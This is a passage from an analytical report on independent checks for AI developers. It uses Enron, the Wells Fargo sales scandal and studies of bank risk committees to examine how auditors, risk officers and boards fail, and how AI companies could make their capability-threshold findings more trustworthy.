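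Other evidence suggests that Anthropic is cautious. A critic who disputed its finding on research was convinced by its finding on CB-2 in the same article. Anthropic also gave METR the access that exposed how close the research figure was. It restricted Mythos 5 at first to a small group of people defending computer systems, mainly because of the model's hacking ability, for which its policy no longer had a threshold. A company that wanted only to avoid costs would not have volunteered for that restriction. This shows that Anthropic's executives will accept a costly restriction they control, but not that they would accept a finding that forced one on them.

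The most useful new evidence would be dates, which a company could record for each model: when testers first saw a worrying result, when the safeguards were ready, and when somebody declared that the model had crossed the threshold. If declarations regularly came soon after the safeguards were finished, no matter when the worrying result appeared, cost would be the likelier explanation. One clear case of a company declaring a crossing with no safeguards ready, and then holding back a valuable model for months, would be strong evidence for caution. OpenAI's handling of Astra comes closest, but the company had a release plan within 25 days.

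A company could also ask outside experts to judge its past decisions again. The experts would receive the test results for past models, including those just below a threshold, but not the model's name, the company's finding or the state of its safeguards. If they found crossings about as often as the company had, both for thresholds that require a cheap response and for those that require an expensive one, that would be good evidence that cost had not influenced the company's findings. If they agreed with the company on CB-1 but found many more crossings of CB-2 and the research threshold, the company would have good reason to take those determinations away from the people who pay for the response.

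## Enron: an auditor checking its own work

Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had many of the checks that people now propose for AI developers: a chief risk officer, a large risk control group, auditors who saw its deals from the start, and an audit committee led by a former accounting professor. None of them stopped its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, from running partnerships that did business with Enron and profited at its expense. The checks failed for different reasons, so no single remedy would have fixed them all.

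### What Enron hid

Enron traded contracts for gas, electricity and other commodities. This trading required a lot of credit, so Enron needed a good credit rating. To get one, it wanted to report low debt and steady profits, so it moved assets and debts into separate companies called special purpose entities. Accounting rules let Enron leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity and had put at risk an investment worth at least 3% of the entity's assets.

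A committee of Enron's board, led by the law school dean William Powers, later investigated the entities that Fastow and his staff ran and found that some had broken these rules (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, *Report of Investigation*, 2002). One, Chewco, had bought its share of an Enron investment fund almost entirely with borrowed money, so it lacked the independent 3%. When Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and one other entity, it added $628 million to its reported debt for 2000.

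Fastow managed two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that bought assets Enron wanted off its books, often just before it reported its results. Enron sold them seven assets in late 1999 and later bought back five. The partnerships made a profit on each of those deals, even when an asset seemed to have lost value.

The partnerships also sold Enron false protection against losses. Enron had paid $10 million for shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron had counted the gain as profit but could not yet sell the shares, so it wanted a hedge, a contract under which somebody else would bear the loss if the price fell. An entity run by Fastow agreed to do this, but it would have to pay mainly with Enron shares that Enron had supplied, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. If the share prices of Rhythms and Enron both fell, the entity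 could not pay.

In 2000 Enron repeated the idea on a larger scale with entities called the Raptors. They accounted for $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax profit that Enron reported for the second half of that year. Then Enron's shares fell, and so did the investments that the shares were supposed to protect. In October 2001 Enron announced a loss of $544 million on the partnerships and cut its reported shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, and within seven weeks it was bankrupt.

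### Andersen's two roles

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited Enron since 1985, according to a complaint by the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy. It also did extensive internal audit work for Enron and sold it consulting, an arrangement Enron called an "integrated audit". The outside auditor was also doing much of the third line's work.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Over several years Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals, so its auditors were judging deals that their own firm had helped to design.

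Robert Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's audit committee, thought the company benefited from having Andersen involved from the beginning. Early involvement does let an auditor catch a mistake before anyone signs, but once the auditor has approved a deal's design, it can't reject the design later without admitting an error.

Andersen's staff had serious doubts in private. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, one of its accounting specialists, called a partnership run by Enron's finance chief "terrible from a business point of view". David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, agreed but required only that Enron's chief executive and board approve the partnership. The directors later said that Andersen's support had reassured them, so each side was relying on the other's approval.

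On February 5, 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and whether to drop Enron as a client. They decided to keep Enron. A week later Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had found no material weaknesses. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that he mentioned the partners' concerns, even though the committee apparently met him without Enron's managers present.

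### The removal of Carl Bass

Carl Bass belonged to the Andersen unit that advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. He began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. Among other things, he questioned a $50 million gain on a deal with the video rental company Blockbuster and thought the Raptors hid a $100 million loss. Enron's auditors overruled him, and some of their memos falsely recorded that he had agreed with them. They didn't correct the memos until autumn 2001.

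In March 2001 Andersen removed Bass from Enron matters at Enron's request. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note: "Client sees need to replace Carl". Bass had never complained to Enron about the Raptors and wrote that he did not understand how the company knew his views, which someone at Andersen had presumably passed on.

Bass had not designed the Raptors, so he was not reviewing his own work. He lost his role because a client that paid about $1 million a week wanted him removed. Andersen stood to lose far more than Enron's fees, and the scandal ended its business of auditing public companies in 2002. But Duncan's position depended on this one client, and a partner who deals with a client every day may not act on the firm's concern for its reputation.

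### A risk group that could not stop a deal

Vincent Kaminski, who led a team of analysts in Enron's risk control group, studied the Rhythms hedge in June 1999. He said he strongly advised the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, against it because Fastow had a conflict of interest, the terms favoured the partnership, and the hedge depended on Enron's own shares. Buy told Powers and colleagues that he did not remember this. The deal went ahead, and early in 2000 Kaminski's team estimated a 68% chance that the entity could not pay.

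In July 1999 Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, moved Kaminski's team out of risk control and into the trading business. In trial testimony published by Famous Trials, Kaminski recalled Skilling telling him of complaints that the team acted "more like cops". Kaminski had looked for other deals that his team had opposed at about that time and found none. Skilling, a defendant at the trial, said in testimony also published by Famous Trials that Kaminski was happy to move and that risk control still had "plenty of cops". The timing favours Kaminski's account but does not prove the motive, and either way the analyst who had objected no longer worked in risk control.

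Kaminski could only advise. Buy had more power. From October 1999, the board required him and the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, to approve every deal with LJM2. Both men interpreted this duty narrowly. Buy mainly assessed the risk to Enron, and Causey mainly checked that the right people in the business had signed. Skilling said he would sign if those two had. Nobody took responsibility for judging whether the deals were fair to Enron. The approval form came with its compliance boxes already ticked, and some deals apparently never reached Buy or Causey.

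In at least 13 deals, the people negotiating for Enron reported to Fastow, who was on the other side. Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, worked under Fastow. In his notes for a meeting with Skilling in March 2000, McMahon complained of pressure to agree to a deal he thought was bad for Enron. Soon afterwards he accepted a transfer to another job.

### A board that did not test its controls

Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from businesses that dealt with the company. The board approved exceptions for Fastow three times. It approved LJM1 in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East.

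The directors knew that Fastow had a conflict of interest and relied on controls to contain it, including a yearly review by the audit committee. In February 2000 the committee received a single page listing eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on it. Powers and colleagues heard that such reviews took only 10 to 15 minutes. The committee's members never asked to see an approval form. Most of the forms were only a few pages long, and reading them would have shown that some lacked signatures.

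The directors also decided in October 2000 to review what Fastow earned from the partnerships. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the pay committee, asked Enron's head of compensation for the outside income of all senior officers. He did not name Fastow, because he wanted to avoid gossip. He asked twice, got nothing and let the matter drop. A year later, after a newspaper wrote about the partnerships, he and another director called Fastow, who told them he had made $45 million. The board put Fastow on leave the next day.

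Enron's directors argued that they could not be blamed for problems others had concealed from them. This was partly true. Fastow had told one committee to expect LJM2 to earn about 18% a year, but five months later he showed LJM2's investors a projection of 51%. Powers and colleagues excused the board for what it could not have known but faulted it for not demanding more information. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was harsher, concluding that much of what was wrong "was not concealed" from the directors. The telephone call supports the criticism, because it produced an answer the board could have demanded a year earlier.

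### Self-review, pay and unused power

People often use "lack of independence" to describe three separate faults at Enron. Andersen reviewed its own work, Enron's managers had influence over the fees and careers of those who checked them, and the board did not use its power.

If Enron had bought its consulting from another firm, Andersen would not have been judging its own designs, but it would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose. If a public body had chosen and paid the auditor instead, Andersen would have had less reason to please Enron, but it would still have been reluctant to find fault with deals it had advised on. Even an auditor free of both problems could only have refused to approve the accounts, because the decision to forbid the partnerships belonged to the chief executive and the board.

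Several of Enron's directors had financial ties to the company, and in 2000 it valued a director's pay at about $350,000, more than twice the average at large American companies. Some of their reluctance to press managers may therefore have come from money as well as inattention.

An AI company that took the determination away from a model's builders would end self-review but could still have the other two faults.

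### What the law changed

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, had tried to restrict consulting by auditors before Enron collapsed. In September 2000 Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, wrote to the SEC about the proposal. According to PBS, Duncan secretly helped write the letter as part of the accounting industry's campaign against the reform. The SEC settled for a weaker rule that November. The rule banned some kinds of consulting for audit clients and made companies disclose what they paid their auditors (Palmrose and Saul, *The Push for Auditor Independence*, 2001).

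Congress went further in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq tightened their rules for listed companies the next year.

| Fault | Main changes | What the rules still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing one's own work | An outside auditor may not do a client's internal audit, bookkeeping, valuations or certain other work. NYSE companies must have an internal audit function and may not outsource it to their outside auditor. | The auditor can sell tax advice and some other services if the audit committee approves. |
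| Payment by those being checked | The audit committee, not management, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The lead audit partner changes at least every five years. A new public body inspects audit firms. | The company still pays for its own audit. |
| A board that does not use its power | Most directors must be independent, and they must meet regularly without managers. Audit committee members may not take consulting fees from the company. Companies must disclose exceptions to their codes of conduct for senior executives. | Directors can approve a deal after a brief look. |

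Some of these rules would have changed things at Enron. John Wakeham, an audit committee member whom the company paid $72,000 for consulting in 2000, would have had to give up one of the two roles. The board did not regularly meet without managers and would have had to start. Investors would have learned promptly that the board had made an exception for the finance chief.

Other provisions of the Act required what Enron already did. Its board had voted on the exceptions, and its audit committee included trained accountants. The Act also makes managers assess their controls over financial reporting and requires auditors of larger companies to report on those controls. The reliability of such a report depends on the auditor. Andersen had already agreed to examine Enron's controls for 2000, and Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen's opinion would be favourable.

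The reforms did least for someone in Kaminski's position. The Act protects employees who report fraud, but he was objecting to a bad deal. Neither the Act nor the stock exchanges' rules gave risk officers the power to stop such a deal.

### No comparison, and the benefit of hindsight

Enron shows how these checks can fail, but not how often they do. Many large companies bought consulting from their auditors in 2000, and most of them did not collapse. If, say, four in five companies bought it, investigators would find the practice at most failed companies even if it were harmless. Enron cannot be compared with an otherwise identical company whose auditor sold it no consulting, so only studies of many companies can begin to show whether the practice does harm.

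Self-review may not explain all of Andersen's mistakes. The firm admitted that it had wrongly judged the Rhythms entity to have enough independent money. Its papers suggest that it may have valued the entity's Enron shares as if they could be sold freely, although their sale was restricted. An auditor with no other business at Enron could have made the same error. Powers and colleagues could not settle the question, because Andersen's staff would not speak to them and they had no power to compel anyone.

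The investigators also knew the outcome. In February 2001 the audit committee received a two-page list of deals that mentioned four Raptors, although the directors maintained that they knew of only three. The Senate subcommittee suggested that asking about the list might have exposed the fourth. It might have, but the clue is much easier to notice for someone who already knows that the Raptors brought the company down. Opinions about auditors also changed after the collapse. Senator Paul Sarbanes, whose name is on the 2002 Act, had written to the SEC in 2000 to question its proposed restrictions, according to Capital News Service's *Mikulski, Sarbanes Sent Letters Questioning Restrictions on Accounting Firms* (2002).

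Neuhausen, Kaminski and Bass all objected in 1999, when Enron was still widely admired, and that is the best answer to the charge of hindsight. But investigators rarely collect objections to deals that turned out well, so nobody knows how often such warnings are right. An AI company could find out how often its own internal warnings are right by recording every objection to a determination as soon as someone raises it, including objections about models that later prove harmless.

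## Wells Fargo: auditors who saw the problem and did not escalate it

Wells Fargo's internal auditors were formally much more independent than Arthur Andersen had been at Enron. They did not sell services to the managers they checked, and their head reported to a committee of the board. They knew for years that branch staff were cheating to meet sales targets. But the directors learned how many people the bank had dismissed for cheating only in September 2016, from a settlement with regulators. The auditors had not tested the branches where the cheating took place, and they had not told the board that they hadn't.

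### Sales targets and unauthorised accounts

Wells Fargo's Community Bank division ran more than 6,000 branches and tried to sell each customer as many products as possible. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with an outside law firm, found that managers called the sales targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. But employees who cheated blamed pressure from their managers more often than the bonuses, and many feared losing their jobs if they missed a target.

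Some employees opened accounts without customers' consent, and some temporarily moved customers' money into the new accounts so that they seemed to be in use. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised. Including credit cards, the total was as many as 2.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices between January 2011 and March 2016, and in September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, later put the bank's total losses from the scandal at more than $3 billion.

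In 2004 an internal investigator at Wells Fargo reported that cases of cheating had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or ending the targets. The report went to the then chief auditor, among others, but the directors found no evidence that anyone escalated it. Allegations rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013.

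By late 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, knew that the division was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for cheating. He was pleased, because he took it to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and it caught a similar share every year. Sales targets that encouraged cheating explained this better than a few dishonest employees did. Stumpf had championed the sales model for years, and he preferred to blame the employees.

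### Risk staff who answered to the branches' boss

Wells Fargo formally had all three lines. The Community Bank, under Carrie Tolstedt, was the first line and set the targets. Claudia Russ Anderson led the division's own risk staff. She reported to Tolstedt and had only a secondary reporting line to the central risk department, which was the second line. The head of that department, Michael Loughlin, could advise the division and warn the board, but he could not order Tolstedt to change anything.

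In 2012 Loughlin asked the division to explain to the bank's management risk committee whether its targets led to poor sales. He found the answer very unsatisfactory. After a regional head complained to him about the targets, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. Loughlin then invited the division's head of human resources to give a presentation on staff turnover, but Tolstedt objected, and it did not take place until the following June.

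Russ Anderson could have gone around Tolstedt to Loughlin, but colleagues told the directors' investigators that she was "running interference" for her boss. She complained that Michael Bacon, the bank's head of investigations, made the problem sound worse than it was. When Loughlin's staff wanted a presentation to cover the current state of the problem, she preferred to describe it orally because regulators would read the slides.

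Loughlin also misjudged the problem. In December 2014 he told the chair of the board's risk committee that there was a "good story" to tell about the division's progress, and two months later the bank's risk report lowered its rating of sales practices from high risk to medium. In May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank over those practices.

More staff would not have solved this. Wells Fargo had more than 10,000 people monitoring risk by February 2016, but nobody in the central department was responsible for sales practices until 2015. Loughlin depended on Russ Anderson for much of what he knew about the division, so he could be wrong even when he tried to be careful.

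### What internal audit tested

Internal audit, the third line, kept rating the division's controls as effective. In December 2013, the month the Los Angeles Times published the second of two articles about cheating in the branches, the auditors gave that rating to the team that handled allegations about sales. They reasoned that the team investigated allegations and the bank dismissed employees found guilty. They did not ask why so many employees were cheating, and by their logic a growing number of dismissals could count as evidence that the control was working.

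The auditors had reviewed the bonus plans in 2012 and concluded that measures of quality and customer service adequately balanced the emphasis on sales. They based this mainly on the written plans and did not interview bankers. They rated the division's culture "Strong" in 2013 and 2014. They also relied on the division's own inspectors to check branches until 2014, and stopped only after finding that the division had not fully fixed problems from 2012.

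The bank's management risk committee ranked sales practices among its top five risks for almost all of 2014 to 2016, and bank policy required audits of high-risk areas at least every two years. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) found that no audit in those three years tested for sales misconduct in the branches. In 2014, for example, the auditors examined telephone and online sales.

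One audit of how branches opened accounts would have covered the problem with sales practices. In June 2015 the OCC had criticised the bank's limited auditing of those practices. The bank had promised a comprehensive approach and named Paul McLinko, the division's audit director, as one of the people responsible. That October, McLinko approved removing sales practices from the audit. Reports to the board's audit committee in November and the following February still listed them as part of the audit's focus. Chief auditor David Julian, McLinko's superior, testified that he did not learn of the change until March 2016. Later reports to the committee mentioned only account opening and did not explain that the auditors had dropped sales practices.

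Directors who read that controls are effective will probably assume that somebody tested the most important ones. An auditor can prevent this mistake by listing every high risk with the date and scope of its last test, including risks with no test. The same list would help the directors of an AI company, who might otherwise take "no model failed our hacking tests" as reassurance about a version nobody had tested.

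### What the directors heard

| Date | Who heard it | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Audit committee | Figures on sales investigations, among many others, with no sign that they were important |
| February 2014 | Risk committee and full board | Sales practices were a significant risk, which the risk committee's report rated high and rising |
| February 2015 | Full board | The risk had fallen to medium |
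| April 2015 | Risk committee | Controls were improving, and individual employees were to blame |
| May 2015 | Risk committee | The bank had dismissed 230 people after an investigation that began in southern California |
| May 2016 | Audit committee | 1,327 people had lost their jobs over sales practices in 2014, and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | Full board | The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since 2011 |

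The May 2015 meeting was the best chance to correct the directors' understanding. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee, had asked for a full account after the Los Angeles lawsuit, and Stumpf told the staff preparing it to include the number of dismissals. A draft put the figure at about 1% a year, but somebody deleted it during a conference call. None of the participants the investigators interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, argued that the figure was unreliable, although the head of investigations had defended it. His unit had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

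The directors left the meeting believing that there had been 200 to 300 dismissals, mostly in southern California. Julian, who had been receiving the investigators' reports since at least early 2013, told the committee at the same meeting that audits had found nothing systemic, according to handwritten notes. This was literally true, but the audits had not looked in the branches. A bank examiner later testified that the statement gave the board false comfort.

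Wells Fargo's directors concluded that managers had misled them, but also that they should have centralised the risk staff earlier, demanded detailed plans and pressed harder for Tolstedt's removal. They had reason to be lenient with themselves, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, criticised them for largely ignoring the board's central role. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) reported that one leading investor advisory firm wanted shareholders to vote out all twelve continuing directors, and another wanted them to vote out six.

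The board asked the right question in May 2015, which Enron's directors usually failed to do. But it accepted an answer from the division it was asking about. Hernandez could have asked the investigators, who had the number.

### The case against the auditors

In January 2020 the OCC charged Julian and McLinko with recklessly unsafe practices and breaches of their duties to the bank. It initially sought penalties of $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from McLinko. After a 38-day hearing, administrative law judge Christopher McNeil found against both men in December 2022. He recommended raising Julian's penalty to $7 million and McLinko's to $1.5 million, and banning Julian from banking.

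Michael Hsu, the OCC's acting head, made the final decision in January 2025. He imposed the higher penalties on the grounds that both men had failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and had failed to escalate what they knew. He added a separate finding against each of them:

- **Julian** attended a committee that advised on executives' pay, where his role was to give his view of how they had managed risk. In 2016 he did not raise three items he knew about: criticisms from the OCC, a consultant's negative report, and his own department's view that the management of sales risks needed improvement. The committee recommended cutting Russ Anderson's pay by just $9,100.
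- **McLinko** wanted the division to see his team as "more of a partner". He let Russ Anderson make changes to a draft audit report, and he promised her and Tolstedt that there would be no surprises in the reports to the board's committees.

Hsu rejected the ban because the OCC had never asked for one, so Julian had not had a chance to contest it. He also rejected the judge's finding that the two men had gained financially from their misconduct, and conceded that many of their complaints about the judge's written decisions had merit.

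Both men appealed. In April 2025, the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000, which ended the appeal. According to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025), the OCC had new leadership by then, and neither man admitted wrongdoing. The settlement also required them to keep any future bank audits independent or objective. Russ Anderson was still fighting her $10 million OCC fine in court.

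The threat of personal liability may make auditors less willing to stay silent, but this case suggests that the deterrent is not very strong. The penalties came more than eight years after the scandal broke, and Julian's final one was less than 1% of the more than $12 million the bank had paid him between 2012 and 2016. Liability may also lead auditors to report everything for fear of being blamed for an omission, and directors may then miss what matters.

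### The auditors' defence

Auditors told the directors' investigators that an auditor's job was to check whether controls worked as designed. Bacon's unit investigated misconduct, and the business was responsible for finding its causes. This is a serious defence. Bacon's investigators appear to have worked without interference from the branches, and the controls caught thousands of people. Julian had raised the problem at the management risk committee in October 2013, and the board heard about it within months. The OCC accepted that the auditors' work on sales practices in 2013 had been sufficient.

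But the audit department's charter required it to make sure that pay encouraged appropriate behaviour, and its manual required it to identify the root causes of problems. The auditors could have done this by reporting that the targets seemed to be driving the cheating, while leaving the managers to decide whether to lower the targets, abolish them or do something else.

Julian also argued that the controls were changing, so it made sense to follow the division's reports and meetings for a while instead of testing them. The OCC agreed that this can be appropriate, but not as a substitute for years of testing in a high-risk area. If auditors always waited for controls to stop changing, they might never test them.

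Both men argued that they had no duty to tell the board what it already knew or was hearing from others, and that constant repetition would have buried the important warnings. Their argument about repetition has some merit, because before 2014 the audit committee received its figures on sales investigations inside quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages, and nobody seems to have noticed that the figures mattered. But the board did not know that the auditors had not tested the branches, and the auditors were best placed to tell it.

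McLinko's expert witness argued that reporting to the board was Julian's job and that planning the tests belonged to the managers below McLinko. The OCC replied that this would leave him responsible for almost nothing. The argument shows how easily responsibility can be lost within a single line of defense, as well as between lines.

The documents support the OCC's account of what the auditors did, especially the reports that still listed a test as planned after McLinko had cancelled it. The OCC's view of what the law required of the auditors is open to more doubt. The OCC brought the case, its own head decided it, and he judged the auditors mainly by the OCC's standards rather than the professional standards they had cited. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether he was right.

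### Independence without a duty to speak

Andersen risked losing a valuable client if it opposed Enron's managers. Neither the directors nor the OCC found that Tolstedt had any such hold over Julian. He had a direct line to the board, regularly attended its meetings and could have asked for the branches to be tested. But his independence did not by itself give him a reason to report the problem.

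McLinko, by contrast, gave up some of his independence voluntarily. He worked with the same managers for years and wanted them to welcome his team. A company can try to prevent this by moving auditors between divisions, though at an AI company that might waste scarce technical knowledge.

Rules about when to escalate would make escalation depend less on an auditor's character. An AI company could require its auditors to tell the board whenever they dropped a dangerous capability from a planned audit, or whenever confirmed breaches of a safeguard passed a set number. Under similar rules, Wells Fargo's directors would have learned of the cancelled test and the thousand or so dismissals a year, even if no one had decided that the problem was systemic.

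### Rebuilding the checks

Once the scandal became public, Wells Fargo quickly removed the main cause, its sales targets. It announced the decision on September 13, 2016, and the targets were gone by October 1. During 2016 it also moved 4,100 risk staff from the divisions to the central department, and planned to move another 1,100 the next year. The divisions' risk officers now reported to Loughlin. A new office brought together ethics, internal investigations and complaints about sales, and had to report to the full board at least twice a year.

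One of the simplest fixes was an automatic email asking customers to confirm that they had authorised a new account. Customers know whether they asked for an account, and they have no reason to protect the branch's sales figures.

Wells Fargo took far longer to convince regulators that the new checks worked. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years later. Like the rule-out standard, the cap put the burden of proof on the company.

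Seven years is only a rough measure of how long it takes to rebuild a system of checks, because the Federal Reserve's conditions went well beyond sales practices, other misconduct at the bank came to light in the meantime, and a regulator may lift a cap later or earlier than the repairs justify. Still, the reorganisation took a year or two and the cap lasted seven, which suggests that changing reporting lines is the easier part. An AI company would have to keep making decisions while it rebuilt its checks. At the pace that Gomez and colleagues cite, more than twenty major frontier models would appear in seven years.

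## Statistical studies of risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors

Enron and Wells Fargo both had risk officers, auditors and board committees, but two failures can't show whether companies with such checks usually do better than companies without them. Several studies of larger numbers of companies, mostly American banks, have found little sign that having a board risk committee or a chief risk officer makes a bank safer by itself. Banks whose risk staff had more status, or reported directly to the board, did better in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but they may already have been more careful.

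### Why a simple comparison misleads

The main difficulty is selection: banks decide for themselves whether to have a risk committee, and their reasons may also affect their losses.

Suppose there are 100 banks, half of them risky and half safe. Without a risk committee, the risky banks would lose an average of $10 million a year and the safe banks $2 million. A committee would reduce any bank's losses by a fifth. The risky banks have more reason to want one, so 40 of them have a committee, compared with only 10 of the safe banks. The banks with committees then lose more on average than the banks without, even though each committee reduces its own bank's losses.

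The error can also make ineffective committees look effective. Suppose committees have no effect on losses, but cautious people like them, so 40 of the safe banks have one and only 10 of the risky banks do. The committees would then seem to cut losses by more than half.

| | Average loss with a committee | Average loss without one |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky banks have committees, which cut losses by a fifth | $6.7 million | $3.6 million |
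| Mostly safe banks have committees, which do nothing | $3.6 million | $8.4 million |

In the first case, a researcher who compared risky banks only with other risky banks would get the right answer, because those with committees lose $8 million and those without lose $10 million. Researchers try to make this kind of comparison by adjusting for a bank's size, capital and type of business. But they can't adjust for what they can't observe, such as how cautious the managers are.

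There is evidence of selection in both directions. In his dissertation, *Determinants and Consequences of Risk Management Committee* (Hines, 2012), Chris Hines studied financial institutions that created risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and found that riskier institutions were more likely to do so. In 2006, large, complex banks and banks with little capital to absorb losses were more likely to have one, according to Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*

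The chief executive may affect both the controls and the risks. Bushman, Dey and Smith (2017) found weaker risk management at banks whose chief executives they classed as materialistic. Risk management also weakened after a materialistic chief executive replaced one who was not. If such people also take bigger risks, weak controls and large losses will appear together even if the controls have no effect on losses.

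### Committees that companies chose to create

Hines developed his dissertation into an article with Gary Peters, *Voluntary risk management committee formation* (2015), which compared institutions that created a committee between 1994 and 2008 with others that never did. Hines and Peters looked for changes in risk, profits and the use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. They found no consistent evidence that the committees made a practical difference, and concluded that the committees' role was more symbolic, helping companies look responsible to outsiders.

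That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Hines looked at results only a year or two after a company created its committee, and a committee may need longer to change a bank's loans. Selection could also have hidden a real benefit, as in the first case above. Hines said in Missouri State University's *Do recent regulations help the banking industry reduce risk?* that "not all risk committees are created equal", and that their effect could depend on the members' independence, their expertise and the questions they ask.

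In the dissertation, Hines found some evidence that risk fell after institutions created a committee, but only at those that had been at high risk the year before. Committees may help most where risk is highest. But risk often falls after an unusually risky year anyway, so part of the fall might have happened without a committee, unless the comparison institutions had been at equally high risk.

### Committees and officers that the law required

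A law can reduce the selection problem by forcing companies to do something they had not chosen. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed by the US Congress in 2010 after the financial crisis, required publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Companies had until 2015 to comply.

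In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used this law as a natural experiment. They followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and how far it fell on the worst days.

They first compared banks that had to add a committee or an officer with banks that already had one. Suppose the average fall on a bad day shrank from 6% to 4% at the first group and from 5% to 3% at the second. Both groups would have improved by two percentage points, so the new committees would probably not be the cause. Risk did fall after the law passed, and someone who looked only at the banks with new committees could easily have credited the committees.

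They also compared banks just above and just below the size limits. A bank with $11 billion in assets is probably much like one with $9 billion, except that only the larger one must have a committee.

Neither method showed that a committee reduced risk. The first method gave weak evidence that risk officers increased risk, and the second showed no effect from them. Stulz and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the study with the same conclusion about committees.

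This is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of banks that chose committees with banks that did not. But the same law brought in many other rules, which may have affected the two groups differently. The results apply best to banks near the size limits, and a worthwhile effect could be too small to detect among 94 banks. Banks that had to comply may also have done as little as possible, for example by appointing a risk officer without giving that person any real power.

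Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer between 1995 and 2010. Pernell and co-authors attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency to behave less carefully after doing something that seems responsible. At an AI company, product managers might likewise push harder for a release because they assume the new risk officer will stop anything dangerous.

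Stulz and colleagues studied a longer period, 2003 to 2018, and separated banks that created a committee before 2010, presumably by choice, from those that did so in 2010 or later, presumably because of the law. They compared each bank before and after it created the committee, and adjusted for trends that affected all banks.

| | Committee created before 2010 | Committee created in 2010 or later |
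|---|---|---|
| Having a committee | Smaller falls on the worst days, but a more volatile share price and lower returns | No significant change |
| Having more risk expertise on it | Fewer bad loans and better returns for the risk taken | More loan losses but higher profits |

In a 2021 version of the paper, Stulz and colleagues reported that creating a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. The 2026 version keeps that conclusion for banks that the law required to have one, but is more favourable to committees that banks chose to create. Even at those banks, one measure of risk fell while another rose. Those banks also chose when to create a committee, so they may have been improving their risk management in other ways at the same time.

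Banks that set up a risk committee only when the law required it may have had simple businesses that did not need one, or managers who did not want one. A legal requirement mostly changes what these banks do, so the good results at banks that set up committees voluntarily are a poor guide to its effects.

### How a committee can help without lowering risk

Stulz and colleagues argue that a good risk committee need not make a bank safer. A bank earns money by taking risks, and its directors need reliable measures to decide how much risk is worth taking. Accounts show a bank's past losses and follow standard rules. The possible future losses of a trading business are harder to measure, with no standard rulebook, and managers may have reasons to hide bad news. A committee can check whether the measures cover every important risk and whether managers stay within risk limits.

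Risk committees could improve every board's decisions and still leave the average amount of risk that banks take almost unchanged. Suppose directors let a trading desk risk only $50 million because they do not trust its figures. If a committee finds the figures sound and concludes that staff would notice a breach of the limit, the directors might sensibly raise it to $80 million. The bank would then take more risk even though the committee had done its job. At another bank, the committee might find that the figures leave out a large danger, and the directors would lower the limit.

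On this theory, a better test is whether banks with committees earn more for the risk they take. Stulz and colleagues measured this with the Sharpe ratio, which is a share's return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the share's return varies. During the crisis, the ratio did not differ significantly between large banks that had a committee in 2006 and those that did not. It was higher at banks that had chosen to create a committee and put more risk experts on it.

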